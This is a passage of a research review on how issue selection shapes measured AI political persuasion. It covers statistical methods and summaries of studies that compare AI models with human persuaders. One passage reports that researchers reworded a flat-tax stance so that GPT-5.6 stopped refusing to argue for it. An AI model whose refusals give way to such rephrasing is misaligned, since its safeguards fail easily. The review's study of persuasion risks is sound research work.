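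Evidence on extremity is harder to interpret, partly because studies define it differently. Guess and Coppock (2020) counted people as extreme if their initial attitude fell in the top or bottom quarter of the sample, so someone at 55 can count as extreme if most other people are above 60. The extreme group also mixes strong opponents of a message with people who already agree with it. If opponents move a lot and supporters hardly at all, the group's average movement could look ordinary.

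The skeptic cares most about attitude strength, but we can learn little about it from the 15.2-point average for opponents, which combines people who were sure of their view with people who were not. A more direct test would compare people who start at the same rating, say 20, but differ in how certain they are or how much they care. They would have the same room to move, so if the less certain people moved further, a ceiling could not explain the difference.

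## How much effects differ between issues, and which comparisons survive

Large studies can estimate a separate effect for each issue, and these estimates usually vary widely. Much of that variation is noise, because few people discuss any one issue. Even the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, would have only about 109 participants per stance if they were spread evenly.

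### Separating true differences from noise

Between-issue variation is how much the true effects differ. Estimated effects differ more than true ones, because each estimate adds its own sampling error:

*observed variance = true variance + sampling variance*

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a study covers 100 issues, with 60 people in the treatment group and 4 in the control group on each. Changes in ratings have a standard deviation of 17 points in the treatment group and 10 in the control group. For each issue:

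*sampling variance = 17²/60 + 10²/4 = 4.8 + 25 = 29.8*

The standard error is the square root of the sampling variance of 29.8, or about 5.5 points. If the 100 estimates have a standard deviation of 6.2 points, their variance is 38.4. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a variance of 8.6 for the true effects. Their standard deviation is therefore 2.9 points, less than half that of the estimates.

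The extremes are the most misleading. With an average effect of 9 points and bell-shaped variation, the lowest and highest of the 100 issues would typically be:

| | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effects | 6.2 | −7 | 25 |
| True effects | 2.9 | 2 | 16 |

Someone reading the raw estimates would conclude that the AI backfires on some issues, when it actually persuades people on all of them.

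The four control participants in this example account for 25 of the 29.8 squared points of variance. With 40 people in treatment and 24 in control, the standard error would fall from 5.5 to 3.4 points without recruiting anyone else. The researchers could instead compare each issue's treatment group with all 400 control participants, which would reduce the standard error to about 2.2 points. But that works only if control ratings change by the same amount on every issue. If regression to the mean is stronger on some issues than others, the researchers will mistake the difference for persuasion.

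Subtracting the sampling variance gives only a rough estimate. Even with 100 issues, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation in this example runs from 0 to about 4.7 points. The result can also be negative, which researchers report as zero, so an estimate of zero doesn't show that an AI is equally persuasive on every issue.

### Mixed models and partial pooling

In practice, researchers usually estimate the true spread with a mixed model, which analyzes all the issues together:

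*final rating = aⱼ + (b + uⱼ)·T + c·(first rating) + error*

The subscript *j* labels the issue, and *T* again marks treatment (1) or control (0). The average persuasive effect is *b*, and *uⱼ* is how far the effect on issue *j* departs from that average. The model treats these departures as draws from a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's width, which measures how much the effect varies between issues. The term *aⱼ* allows ratings to differ between issues even without persuasion. Including *aⱼ* but leaving out *uⱼ* amounts to assuming that the AI moves people equally far on every issue.

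The model also gives a better estimate for each issue. Suppose the raw estimate for a rent cap is 20 points, in the study where the average is 9. An effect that far above average is more likely to be an ordinary effect plus good luck than a truly exceptional one. Partial pooling therefore moves the estimate toward the average:

*pooled estimate = average + weight × (raw estimate − average)*

*weight = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)*

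The weight here is 8.6/38.4, or 0.22.

| How the researchers estimate the effect for the rent cap | Estimate |
|---|---|
| From the people who discussed the rent cap only | 20.0 |
| By assuming the effect is the same on every issue | 9.0 |
| By partial pooling | 11.5 |
| By partial pooling, with ten times as many people per issue and the same raw estimate | 17.2 |

With more people on each issue, the raw estimate is more reliable and moves less.

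Partially pooled estimates are good guesses about single issues, but they make the issues look too similar. In this example, their standard deviation would be 1.4 points, about half the true 2.9. A researcher who wants to know how much issues differ should report the model's estimate of the spread rather than the spread of either set of estimates.

The model can also include properties of the issues, such as salience or polarization. Each estimate then moves toward the average for similar issues, and *uⱼ* captures only the differences those properties don't explain.

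### Why studies of AI and human persuaders disagree

The same arithmetic applies to differences between studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve comparisons of AI with human persuaders, drawn from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favor (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

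The twelve results disagreed more than chance would explain. The reported I² was 76%, meaning that about three quarters of the variation between estimates was beyond what sampling noise would produce. But I² is a poor measure of how much the choice of issue matters, because it depends on the size of the studies. In the invented example with 100 issues, I² would be only 22%. With ten times as many people per issue, it would rise to 74%, even though the true effects would differ just as much. The published figures imply that the true differences in the meta-analysis had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, or about 2.5 points on a scale where people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25.

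Could the topic explain this disagreement? Hölbling and colleagues tested three possible explanations:

- the topic area (politics, health or other);
- the AI model (GPT-3, GPT-4 or Claude);
- the format (a single message or a conversation).

None of the factors was statistically significant alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies and reduced I² to 36%. In the combined analysis, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.22 standard deviations lower on politics than on health.

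Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the 82% figure without question, writing that the AI model, the format and the topic explained most of the variation, and uses this to explain why newer studies find that AI has an advantage. But Hölbling and colleagues warn that their combined statistical model may be overfitted, meaning it may fit the quirks of these particular studies.

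Each of the seven studies in the combined analysis had its own combination of topic, model and format. The analysis estimates six coefficients, nearly one per study, so it could account for most differences between studies whatever their real cause. It also has little basis for separating the effects of topic, model and format, because all four health comparisons used single messages and all three Claude comparisons used conversations. It even found GPT-3 more persuasive than the newer GPT-4.

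"Politics" and "health" are also much broader than a single issue stance. The meta-analysis measured the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, so it couldn't detect an issue on which both are twice as persuasive as usual.

### The level of persuasion and the ranking of persuaders

The choice of issue can change how much AIs persuade people without changing which AI is most persuasive. Suppose one AI moves people 6 points on abortion and 14 on ballast water, and another moves them 3 and 11. Both AIs have effects 8 points larger on ballast water, but the first leads by 3 points on each issue. A study using either issue would identify the more persuasive AI, but it would be weak evidence of how persuasive AI is in general.

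The true ranking of two persuaders reverses only if the usually weaker one has an advantage on a particular issue that outweighs its usual disadvantage. Suppose one AI's lead over another varies between issues with a standard deviation of 2 points. It will be behind on about 31% of issues if its average lead is 1 point, but on only about 2% if its average lead is 4 points. Sampling noise adds further apparent reversals, so a close ranking can change between two issues even when the true ranking is the same on both.

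Some comparisons in experiments with written messages are stable across issues. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* covered policies ranging from a public smoking ban, which was less polarized, to a highly polarized assault weapons ban. AI messages typically moved support by about 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale, and across the studies they were about as effective as messages written by laypeople.

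*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a larger average effect of 9.7 points. Across its policies, people told that a human wrote the message moved 1.0 point further than people told that an AI did, but this difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.9). Labels evidently make little difference overall, though they could still increase persuasion on some issues and reduce it on others, which an average across policies would not show.

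### Seven AI models on two issues

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested whether the ranking of AI models depends on the issue. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans in total. They used two issues, raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. The effects below are changes in the share of people taking the AI's side, not shifts on a 0–100 scale.

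In the first experiment, each of 12,988 people talked to one of four AI models, saw something unrelated, or watched a campaign-style video by a human advocate. Only the tuition issue included the video. For the minimum wage, the human video figure comes from an earlier study, which Chen, Kalla and Le reweighted to match their participants.

| | For in-state tuition | Against a higher minimum wage |
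|---|---|---|
| Average of the four AI models | 20.3 percentage points | 13.6 percentage points |
| Human video | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| AI's advantage | 6.8 | 7.7 |

Both AI and human persuaders had larger effects on tuition than on the minimum wage, but the AI's advantage was about the same on both issues. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both and Gemini 2.5 Flash the second largest. GPT-4.1's effect was 0.2 points larger than Grok 4's on tuition but 1.0 point smaller on the minimum wage. Each estimate has a standard error of more than 1 point, so this reversal could easily be due to chance.

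In the first experiment, the AI argued for one policy and against the other, so we can't separate the effect of the issue from the effect of the side the AI took. In the second experiment, with 6,157 people, the AI argued against each person's existing view, so it argued both for and against each policy. The second experiment also compared a plain instruction to persuade with the instruction from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* to use facts and evidence.

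| Percentage-point effect | Tuition | Minimum wage | Arguing for | Arguing against | Plain instruction | Facts instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The four models ranked in the same order on both issues. If they had all been equally persuasive, an identical order would have occurred by chance one time in 24. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were within 2 points of each other on both issues, so their order is the least certain.

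The side the AI took mattered far more than the issue. The four models' effects averaged about 21 points when the models argued for a policy and 10 when they argued against it, while the averages for the two issues were less than 2 points apart. The larger effect on tuition in the first experiment may therefore have come from the AI arguing for a policy rather than from the issue.

But the AI argued for each policy only with opponents, who were more conservative, and against it only with supporters, so opponents may have been easier to persuade. They may also have started closer to the middle, which would make more of them change sides. Both policies are Democratic positions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of arguing for a policy from the effect of arguing for the Democratic side.

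The instruction changed the ranking of models much more than the issue did. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive when told to use facts. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 similarly fell from second place to last, so this probably wasn't luck. A benchmark that used only one instruction could mislead readers about which model is more persuasive, even if its issues were well chosen.

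Two issues are too few for a general estimate, as Chen, Kalla and Le's results show. They had planned to assume that each model had one true effect, but instead used a method that lets the effect vary across issues and sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall effect was 18.7 points with a standard error of 5.1, although its standard error for the minimum wage alone was only 1.4. The overall standard error was larger because effects differed so much across the four combinations of issue and side, which also makes their average an unreliable guide to other issues.

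### Ten issues that champion debaters chose

A contest between AI and expert humans is a stronger test, because the humans had a say in the issues. *AI SYSTEMS OUT-PERSUADE EXPERT HUMANS* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 18,978 text conversations in total. Three of the experiments measured attitudes toward ten UK policy stances. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and a control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

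The experts included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters discussed and voted on the ten stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group of persuaders had to use the same ones. They then spent an average of eight paid hours researching those stances. Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place.

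| Persuader | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The vote makes it unlikely that the AI won because the researchers had picked issues that suited it. The issues may still have helped the AI as much as the humans, because a stance with plenty of good arguments may help both. If so, the 13.9 points may overstate how far AI moves people on policy issues in general, but the comparison with humans still holds.

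The AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. This range overstates how much the true advantage varies, because part of it is noise. The first two experiments had about 650 AI conversations and 420 human ones per issue. If adjusted ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points, noise alone would produce a range of about 4 points even if the true advantage were the same on every issue. The observed range of 6.6 points therefore implies that the true advantage has a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 points across issues, around an average of about 6. If it varies in the same way on other issues, humans would almost never be more persuasive than the AI. But the same debaters selected all ten issues, so these results can't show how much the advantage varies on issues of a very different kind.

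The AI's advantage depended more clearly on people's initial attitudes. It was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, where people were less favorable to the stance than three quarters of participants, and 3.7 pp at the 75th. This difference could simply reflect how much room people had left to move on the scale. If those percentiles were at ratings of 30 and 70 out of 100, for example, the advantage would be about 12% of the remaining room in both cases. The AI also brought 48% of initial opponents over to the stance, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

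The AI's advantage was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 pp for those at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 pp for those at the 25th. Zaller's model predicts a difference in this direction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also divided participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 overlapping subgroups. The advantage was statistically significant in 45 of them.

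The study also applies partial pooling to persuaders instead of issues. An average could hide a few humans who are more persuasive than the AI, but most persuaders had fewer than twenty conversations, so a high individual score could be luck. After partial pooling, the highest of the 318 estimates for individual humans was 9.9 pp, 4 points below the AI. This alone is weak evidence, because partial pooling moves every score toward the average for that person's group, so the researchers repeated the analysis without it. Three of the 318 raw scores were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if every human were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

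For the elite debaters before coaching, the estimated true spread was zero, which can happen when the real differences are small compared with the noise. The researchers substituted a spread of 0.7 points, estimated from all the groups, rather than conclude that all 56 debaters were equally good.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies removed its advantage. In the second experiment, an AI that wrote messages about as short as the debaters' and took about as long to reply was as persuasive as the coached debaters (difference 0.0 pp, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, those that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

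The AI's lead might therefore shrink on an issue with few facts to cite, or where people won't read long messages. The first possibility is a guess, because the researchers limited the AI's writing and didn't vary how much evidence was available.

The AI also remained more persuasive than the humans after most of the persuasion had faded. When 2,782 participants rated the stances again, a median of ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, a remaining difference of 1.5 pp (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4).

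### Phone calls about defense and aid to the poor

Some comparisons show no difference on average but still depend on the position the AI takes. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment in which AI callers with male or female voices phoned about 4,300 Americans. All the callers had the same instructions, so the researchers could vary the voice without changing how the AI argued. Half the participants discussed government spending on national defense, which people tend to associate with men, and half discussed aid to the poor, which people tend to associate with women (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*).

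The calls changed people's views more on defense than on aid. Americans were closely divided on both issues, so a large difference in baseline support is unlikely to be the reason. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall, but female voices, unlike male voices, were somewhat less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflict with gender stereotypes.

A study using only such positions might have concluded that male voices are more persuasive, while one using only stereotypical positions might have found no difference. The evidence for this penalty is weaker than for the overall result. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study, says the finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing. The report also says the calls lasted two to three minutes, so the AI had much less time to argue than in the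 contest with debaters.

### When a model refuses to argue

The choice of issue can most clearly reverse a ranking of AI models when one of them refuses to argue for some stances. Suppose one model moves people 12 points when it argues but refuses three stances in ten, where it has no effect, while another argues for every stance and moves people 10 points. The first model averages 8.4 points across all stances and ranks below the second, but it ranks above the second if a study includes only stances that both will argue for.

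| Issue set | Model that sometimes refuses | Model that never refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten stances, including the three it refuses | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Only the seven stances it will argue for | 12.0 | 10.0 |

Either model can come first, depending on which stances the researchers include. Both results are correct. The first row shows what someone would achieve by assigning each model all ten stances, and the second shows how persuasive each model is when it cooperates. Researchers can report both if they record refusals. Excluding refused conversations is riskier when a model refuses some people but not others on the same stance, because the people who remain may be easier or harder to persuade than those it refused.

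Refusals can't explain how models ranked in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, because a model declined to persuade in only one conversation, where Claude discussed both sides instead. But those experiments covered two ordinary policy disputes, tuition and the minimum wage. GPT-5 was more persuasive than Grok 4 on both. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told AI models to argue for conspiracy theories, GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, usually declined and so was less persuasive than Grok 4.

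## Persuadable, contested or representative issues: how studies have chosen

The right set of issues depends on what the researchers want to know. Suppose three teams test an AI that could argue for any of 100 stances. It would move people 14 points on the 20 stances that few people have thought about, 9 points on the 60 ordinary ones and 4 points on the 20 that dominate elections.

| What the team wants to know | Stances it uses | Average effect |
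|---|---|---|
| Does a safeguard weaken AI persuasion, or how large can persuasion get? | The 20 most persuadable | 14 points |
| Could AI change an election? | The 20 most contested | 4 points |
| How persuasive is AI on political issues in general? | All 100, or a random sample of them | 9 points |

All three averages are correct, but each would mislead if used to answer another team's question. Each way of choosing issues also has its own bias. Issues that showed the most persuasion in an earlier test probably did so partly by luck. Contested national issues are a poor guide to smaller votes, where people know less and have weaker loyalties. A broad sample leaves out any issue missing from the list it was drawn from.

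### Early tests on persuadable issues

Anthropic chose persuadable issues for its 2024 study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its researchers preferred less polarized topics, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration, because they expected people to have firmer views on issues the public had argued about for years. They picked 28 topics and wrote opposing claims on each. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it written by a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again.

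The best argument for this choice is that Anthropic wanted to compare its models with each other and with human writers. If nobody changes their mind about abortion after reading a short argument, good and bad writers both score zero, so the comparison needs topics where ratings can move. Anthropic found that arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model, were about as persuasive as arguments written by people. But the study doesn't show how far either kind of argument would move people on abortion.

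Anthropic also chose the issues for its control group by how firmly people hold their views on them. Control participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed. This suggests that people weren't changing their ratings just to please the researchers. The result is weak evidence of how much ratings on space ethics would drift without any argument, because people are far less sure of their views on that topic.

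OpenAI took its issues from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The company had models such as o1, released in 2024, write replies to existing posts. Human raters then judged how persuasive these replies were compared with replies by forum members. OpenAI placed o1 at around the 80th to 90th percentile of the human replies.

The forum supplies real opinions, along with replies from people who have practiced persuading strangers. But it selects people as well as issues, because anyone who posts there has said they are open to changing their mind, and people have little reason to post a view they won't reconsider. OpenAI also had raters judge the replies in place of the original posters, so the test didn't measure whether any poster changed their mind. A high percentile means that the AI writes better arguments than most forum members,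 but it doesn't measure how far those arguments move opinion.

More recent studies have also sought persuadable participants. Costello and colleagues recruited undecided people to compare arguments for and against conspiracy theories. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued against each participant's preference, and the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to persuade a machine.

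A trivial topic suits this experiment because participants' political views don't interfere, but the result may not hold on other topics. In the study of 955 people who believed conspiracy theories, persuasion was similar whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Perhaps people with a belief to defend argue back regardless of who they think they are talking to.

### Sixty stances that had moved people before

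Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr made the most deliberate choice of persuadable issues, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They tested whether telling people that they are talking to a chatbot protects them from persuasion. They ran the test in the week before 2 August 2026, when a rule in the European Union's AI Act requiring companies to tell people this took effect. Each of the 1,500 UK participants talked to a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, that argued for one of 60 policy stances.

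| What participants saw | Average rise in support on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, the chatbot's aim of changing their opinion, and its instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the chatbot's intent roughly halved the shift.

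Persuadable issues made a reduction in persuasion easier to detect. Halving a 12-point shift produces a 6-point difference between groups, while halving a 4-point shift produces a 2-point difference, which would take about nine times as many participants to detect.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took four stances from each of 15 policy areas in Hackenburg and colleagues' data, rather than the 60 highest-ranked overall, which might have come mostly from a few areas or from one side of politics. In each area, they chose the most persuasive Conservative-leaning stance, the most persuasive Labour-leaning one, and the next two in the ranking. Before ranking, they slightly penalized stances that nearly everyone already supported or opposed, and stances worded almost like another.

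The final set had 27 Conservative-leaning stances, 23 Labour-leaning ones and 10 neutral or bipartisan ones. Their adjusted effects in the earlier data ranged from 10.1 to 21.3 points. Covering every area meant including some less persuadable stances, so 21 of the 60 were not among the 60 most persuadable, and the lowest ranked 235th of 688.

The researchers also had to reword one stance so that the AI would argue for it. In test runs, GPT-5.6 refused five times out of ten to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". They changed the ending to say that some lower-income people "may pay more tax", and the model then argued for it every time. The new wording is probably also easier for people to accept, so rewording stances to get a model to argue for them can make an issue set slightly milder.

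To test whether the protection from disclosing intent depended on having picked persuadable issues, the researchers split the 60 stances at the median of their expected persuadability. Compared with no disclosure, disclosing intent reduced the shift by 6.2 points in the less persuadable half and 7.6 points in the more persuadable half. The researchers also estimate that disclosing intent reduced persuasion on all 60 stances, but each group had only about eight people per stance, so those estimates come mostly from the overall average through partial pooling.

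Even the less persuadable half of the issues came from the top third of the ranking, so the split can't show what disclosure does on issues where AI barely persuades. If a chatbot moves people 4 points on an issue and disclosure halves any effect, 2 points would remain. If disclosure instead subtracts about 6 points on every issue, people would end up 2 points further from the chatbot's stance than they began. The results in the two halves are too similar and too uncertain to distinguish these possibilities.

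Participants rated the importance of their issue to them at about 43 out of 100 on average. This is consistent with the selected stances being easy to shift, but it is only weak evidence without the same figure for the stances left off the list.

### The winner's curse

Choosing the issues with the largest measured effects causes a problem that statisticians call the winner's curse. An issue can rank at the top because the AI really is persuasive on it, or because the few people who discussed it happened to be easy to persuade. Chance is more likely to have inflated the estimates at the top of a ranking, so the effects tend to be smaller when researchers test the same issues again.

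In the previous section's invented study of 100 issues, the true effects average 9 points with a standard deviation of 2.9, but noise raises the standard deviation of the estimates to 6.2.

| | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All 100 issues | 9 points |
| The ten issues with the highest estimates, as first measured | about 20 points |
| The same ten issues, tested again | about 11 points |
| The ten issues with the highest true effects | about 14 points |

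A team that picked the top ten issues would expect 20 points and get 11. It would also miss many of the best issues, since the true top ten average 14 points. The 20 points would mislead anyone who wanted an upper bound on AI persuasion, because the AI can't repeat that result.

The 12.6-point shift in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study is near the bottom of the 10.1–21.3 range from the earlier data, as the winner's curse would predict. But we can't work out how much of the original effects was luck, because too much else changed:

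- GPT-5.6 is newer than any model in the earlier data and may be more persuasive, which would hide some of the curse.
- Everyone in the new study got the facts-and-evidence instructions that had worked best before, while the earlier conversations used a mixture of strategies.
- The new conversations were shorter, at two to six turns, and the researchers presented them as outreach from a campaign.
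- Every participant talked to a persuasive chatbot, so the 12.6 points are a before-and-after change, with no unpersuaded control group to remove drift.

Average final ratings still differed between the selected stances, with an estimated standard deviation across issues of 2.6 points after adjusting for first ratings and disclosure. But this figure mixes differences in persuasion with differences in drift. A better check would be to give the same AI the same stances again, alongside a control group, and see whether the same ones ranked highest.

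The winner's curse doesn't undermine the comparison between disclosures. The researchers used the same 60 stances in all three groups and randomly assigned people to the groups, so lucky picks affected each group alike.

### Ten stances, then 697 more

Hackenburg and colleagues needed a broad set of issues because they were looking for what makes AI persuasive in general. In three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, they varied the model, its training and its instructions while drawing the issue at random, so their findings about these factors are less likely to depend on a single issue. They estimate that a model trained with ten times as much computing power is 1.6 points more persuasive. They also found that persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional checkable claim the AI made.

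The sample has fewer people than it first seemed. In February 2026, *Science*, which published the paper, issued a correction that distinguishes responses from participants. There were 76,977 responses, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number of people at more than 42,000. In the first study, for instance, participants could have two conversations. Two responses from one person provide less information than responses from two people, because someone who is easy to persuade on one issue may be easy to persuade on another.

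The researchers chose ten stances by hand for the first conversation from polls by YouGov, a British polling company. They wanted stances that covered a range of policy areas, balanced liberal and conservative positions, and had moderate support. They then built a much larger set for the later conversations.

| Step | Number left | What the step did |
|---|---|---|
| Collect every issue topic on YouGov's website | 611 | Started from what a pollster asks the public about |
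| Filter the topics with GPT-4o | 384 | Removed 227 topics that were irrelevant to current UK politics, too specific to the UK, or about named people |
| Have GPT-4o write new stances | 744 | Added 360 stances across 15 policy areas |
| Review everything by hand | 697 | Removed 47 that were irrelevant, unclear, inappropriate or awkwardly worded |

Together with the first ten, this makes 707.

The relevance filter is the least controversial, since topics that play no part in politics don't belong in a study of political persuasion. Removing issues on the other two grounds changes what the average effect describes.

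GPT-4o removed topics that would make little sense in a country such as the United States. This filter would exclude topics like the BBC licence fee and the future of the House of Lords. It makes the results more useful abroad. But British people may have unusually firm views on some British institutions and loosely held views on others, so it is unclear whether the filter raised or lowered the average.

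Removing topics about named people has a clearer effect, because it excludes attitudes toward party leaders and candidates. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, ratings of candidates moved very little. Hackenburg and colleagues' issue set is the broadest available, but their 9.4-point average is an average over policies, so applying it to a contest between two politicians would be a mistake.

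For the added stances, the researchers named 15 areas central to UK politics, such as immigration and healthcare. GPT-4o divided each area into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative stances on each. This ensures that both sides appear equally often and that every area is covered, but some of the stances may not be ones people argue about. GPT-4o was also one of the persuaders, and it may have favored stances that a language model can argue for well. The contest with elite debaters avoided this risk because the debaters voted on their own stances.

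The final review removed only 47 items, about 6%, so it can't have changed the average much unless those items were very unusual. Inflammatory stances are the most likely to seem "inappropriate", and they may be among the hardest to move people on.

The researchers required moderate support only for the first ten stances. When they contacted people again a month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% of the effect remained for those ten stances and 42% for the larger set. This is weak evidence that the requirement didn't make the ten stances unusual, at least in how long persuasion lasts.

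Even with a perfect filter, researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give each issue. Drawing stances at random weights them equally, although a few issues get most of the public's attention. Suppose an AI moves people 10 points on each of 90 minor issues and 4 points on each of 10 major ones. The plain average is 9.4 points. If the major issues take up 80% of people's political conversations, the average weighted by conversation is 5.2 points. Both averages describe persuasion "in general", the first across issues and the second across conversations.

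### Contested issues and the elections they stand for

The case for testing contested issues is that people fear AI persuasion most there. A chatbot that changes views on a rule nobody votes on may pose little danger to democracy, but even a small effect on a close presidential race could matter more. Researchers studying elections should therefore test candidates and the policies they fight over, even though the effects may be small and expensive to measure.

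AI's measured effect can vary widely even among contested issues. In the first experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the AI models changed the share of people on their side by 13.6 percentage points on the minimum wage and 20.3 points on in-state tuition, two issues that divide the American parties. In the US election experiment, the choice between a pro-Harris and a pro-Trump AI changed the share intending to vote for Harris by only 3.1 points. A forecast based on these policy results would have greatly overstated the effect on votes.

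Results from a presidential race probably have the opposite bias, understating how far AI could move people in many other votes. Few voters can name the candidates for many offices, and ballot measures often have no party label.

All these experiments also share an upward bias as forecasts, whichever issue they use, since the researchers decide that the conversation will happen.

### Outside a survey, the issue has to come up

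Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people who had access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One randomly chosen group had a version that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the subject arose naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind about the policy.

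| | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

If ratings on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, these shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The overt conversation was therefore about as persuasive as those in ordinary survey experiments, and more than ten times as persuasive as eight weeks of covert persuasion. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

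The stealth effect could be small because people never heard the arguments (low exposure) or because they heard them and weren't convinced (resistance). The two factors multiply, as receiving and accepting a message do in Zaller's model, so different combinations give the same 0.034.

| Share of people with whom the policy came up | Effect on those people, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 |
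| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

If the policy came up in conversations with only one user in ten, the hidden arguments worked almost as well as the overt conversation among users who encountered them, and low exposure explains nearly all of the gap between the two. If it came up with every user, the arguments themselves were weak. A chatbot that began raising political subjects itself could overcome low exposure, but it would gain little if people had already heard its arguments and rejected them.

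The conversation logs could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could compare people who raised the policy with the stealth chatbot to people who raised it with the ordinary one. Comparing them with everyone else would be unfair, because people who bring up economic policy with a chatbot probably care about it more than others do. The result would apply only to people who bring up the subject themselves.

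Timing may also have contributed to the weak result. The overt conversation came last, whereas people could have seen the hidden arguments weeks before the end. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, more than half of the effect had disappeared after a month. Suspicion of the chatbot's motives is a less likely reason, since the stealth chatbot never revealed them and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people change their views more when they don't know the chatbot's aim.

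Exposure can even reverse the order of issues. Survey experiments tend to find larger effects on obscure issues, but people rarely mention obscure issues to a chatbot. An invented comparison shows the consequence:

| | Rule on ships' ballast water | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Effect when the chatbot argues about it | 12 points | 4 points |
| Share of users who bring it up | 1% | 30% |
| Average effect across all users | 0.12 points | 1.2 points |

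In a survey, the AI is three times as persuasive on ballast water as on immigration, but outside one it has ten times as much effect on opinion about immigration as on opinion about ballast water. Kalla's experiment covered a single economic policy, so it can't show how the result would change for subjects that users raise more or less often.

Other researchers also see attention as the main obstacle. Simon argues that persuading people is the "easy" part and that getting their attention is difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the long, information-filled conversations that worked best in their study may also be the hardest to get people to have. Their participants averaged seven turns when only two were required, which suggests that people will stay in a political conversation once they are in it, although the researchers had paid them to start.

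Tadepalli goes further and argues that the persuasion measured in studies hasn't carried over to the real world, because there is no evidence of it there. That is too strong. Based on the ballast water and immigration example, we should expect an average shift of about one point, which would be very hard to see in election results because they depend on many other things.

### Campaigns choose their issues too

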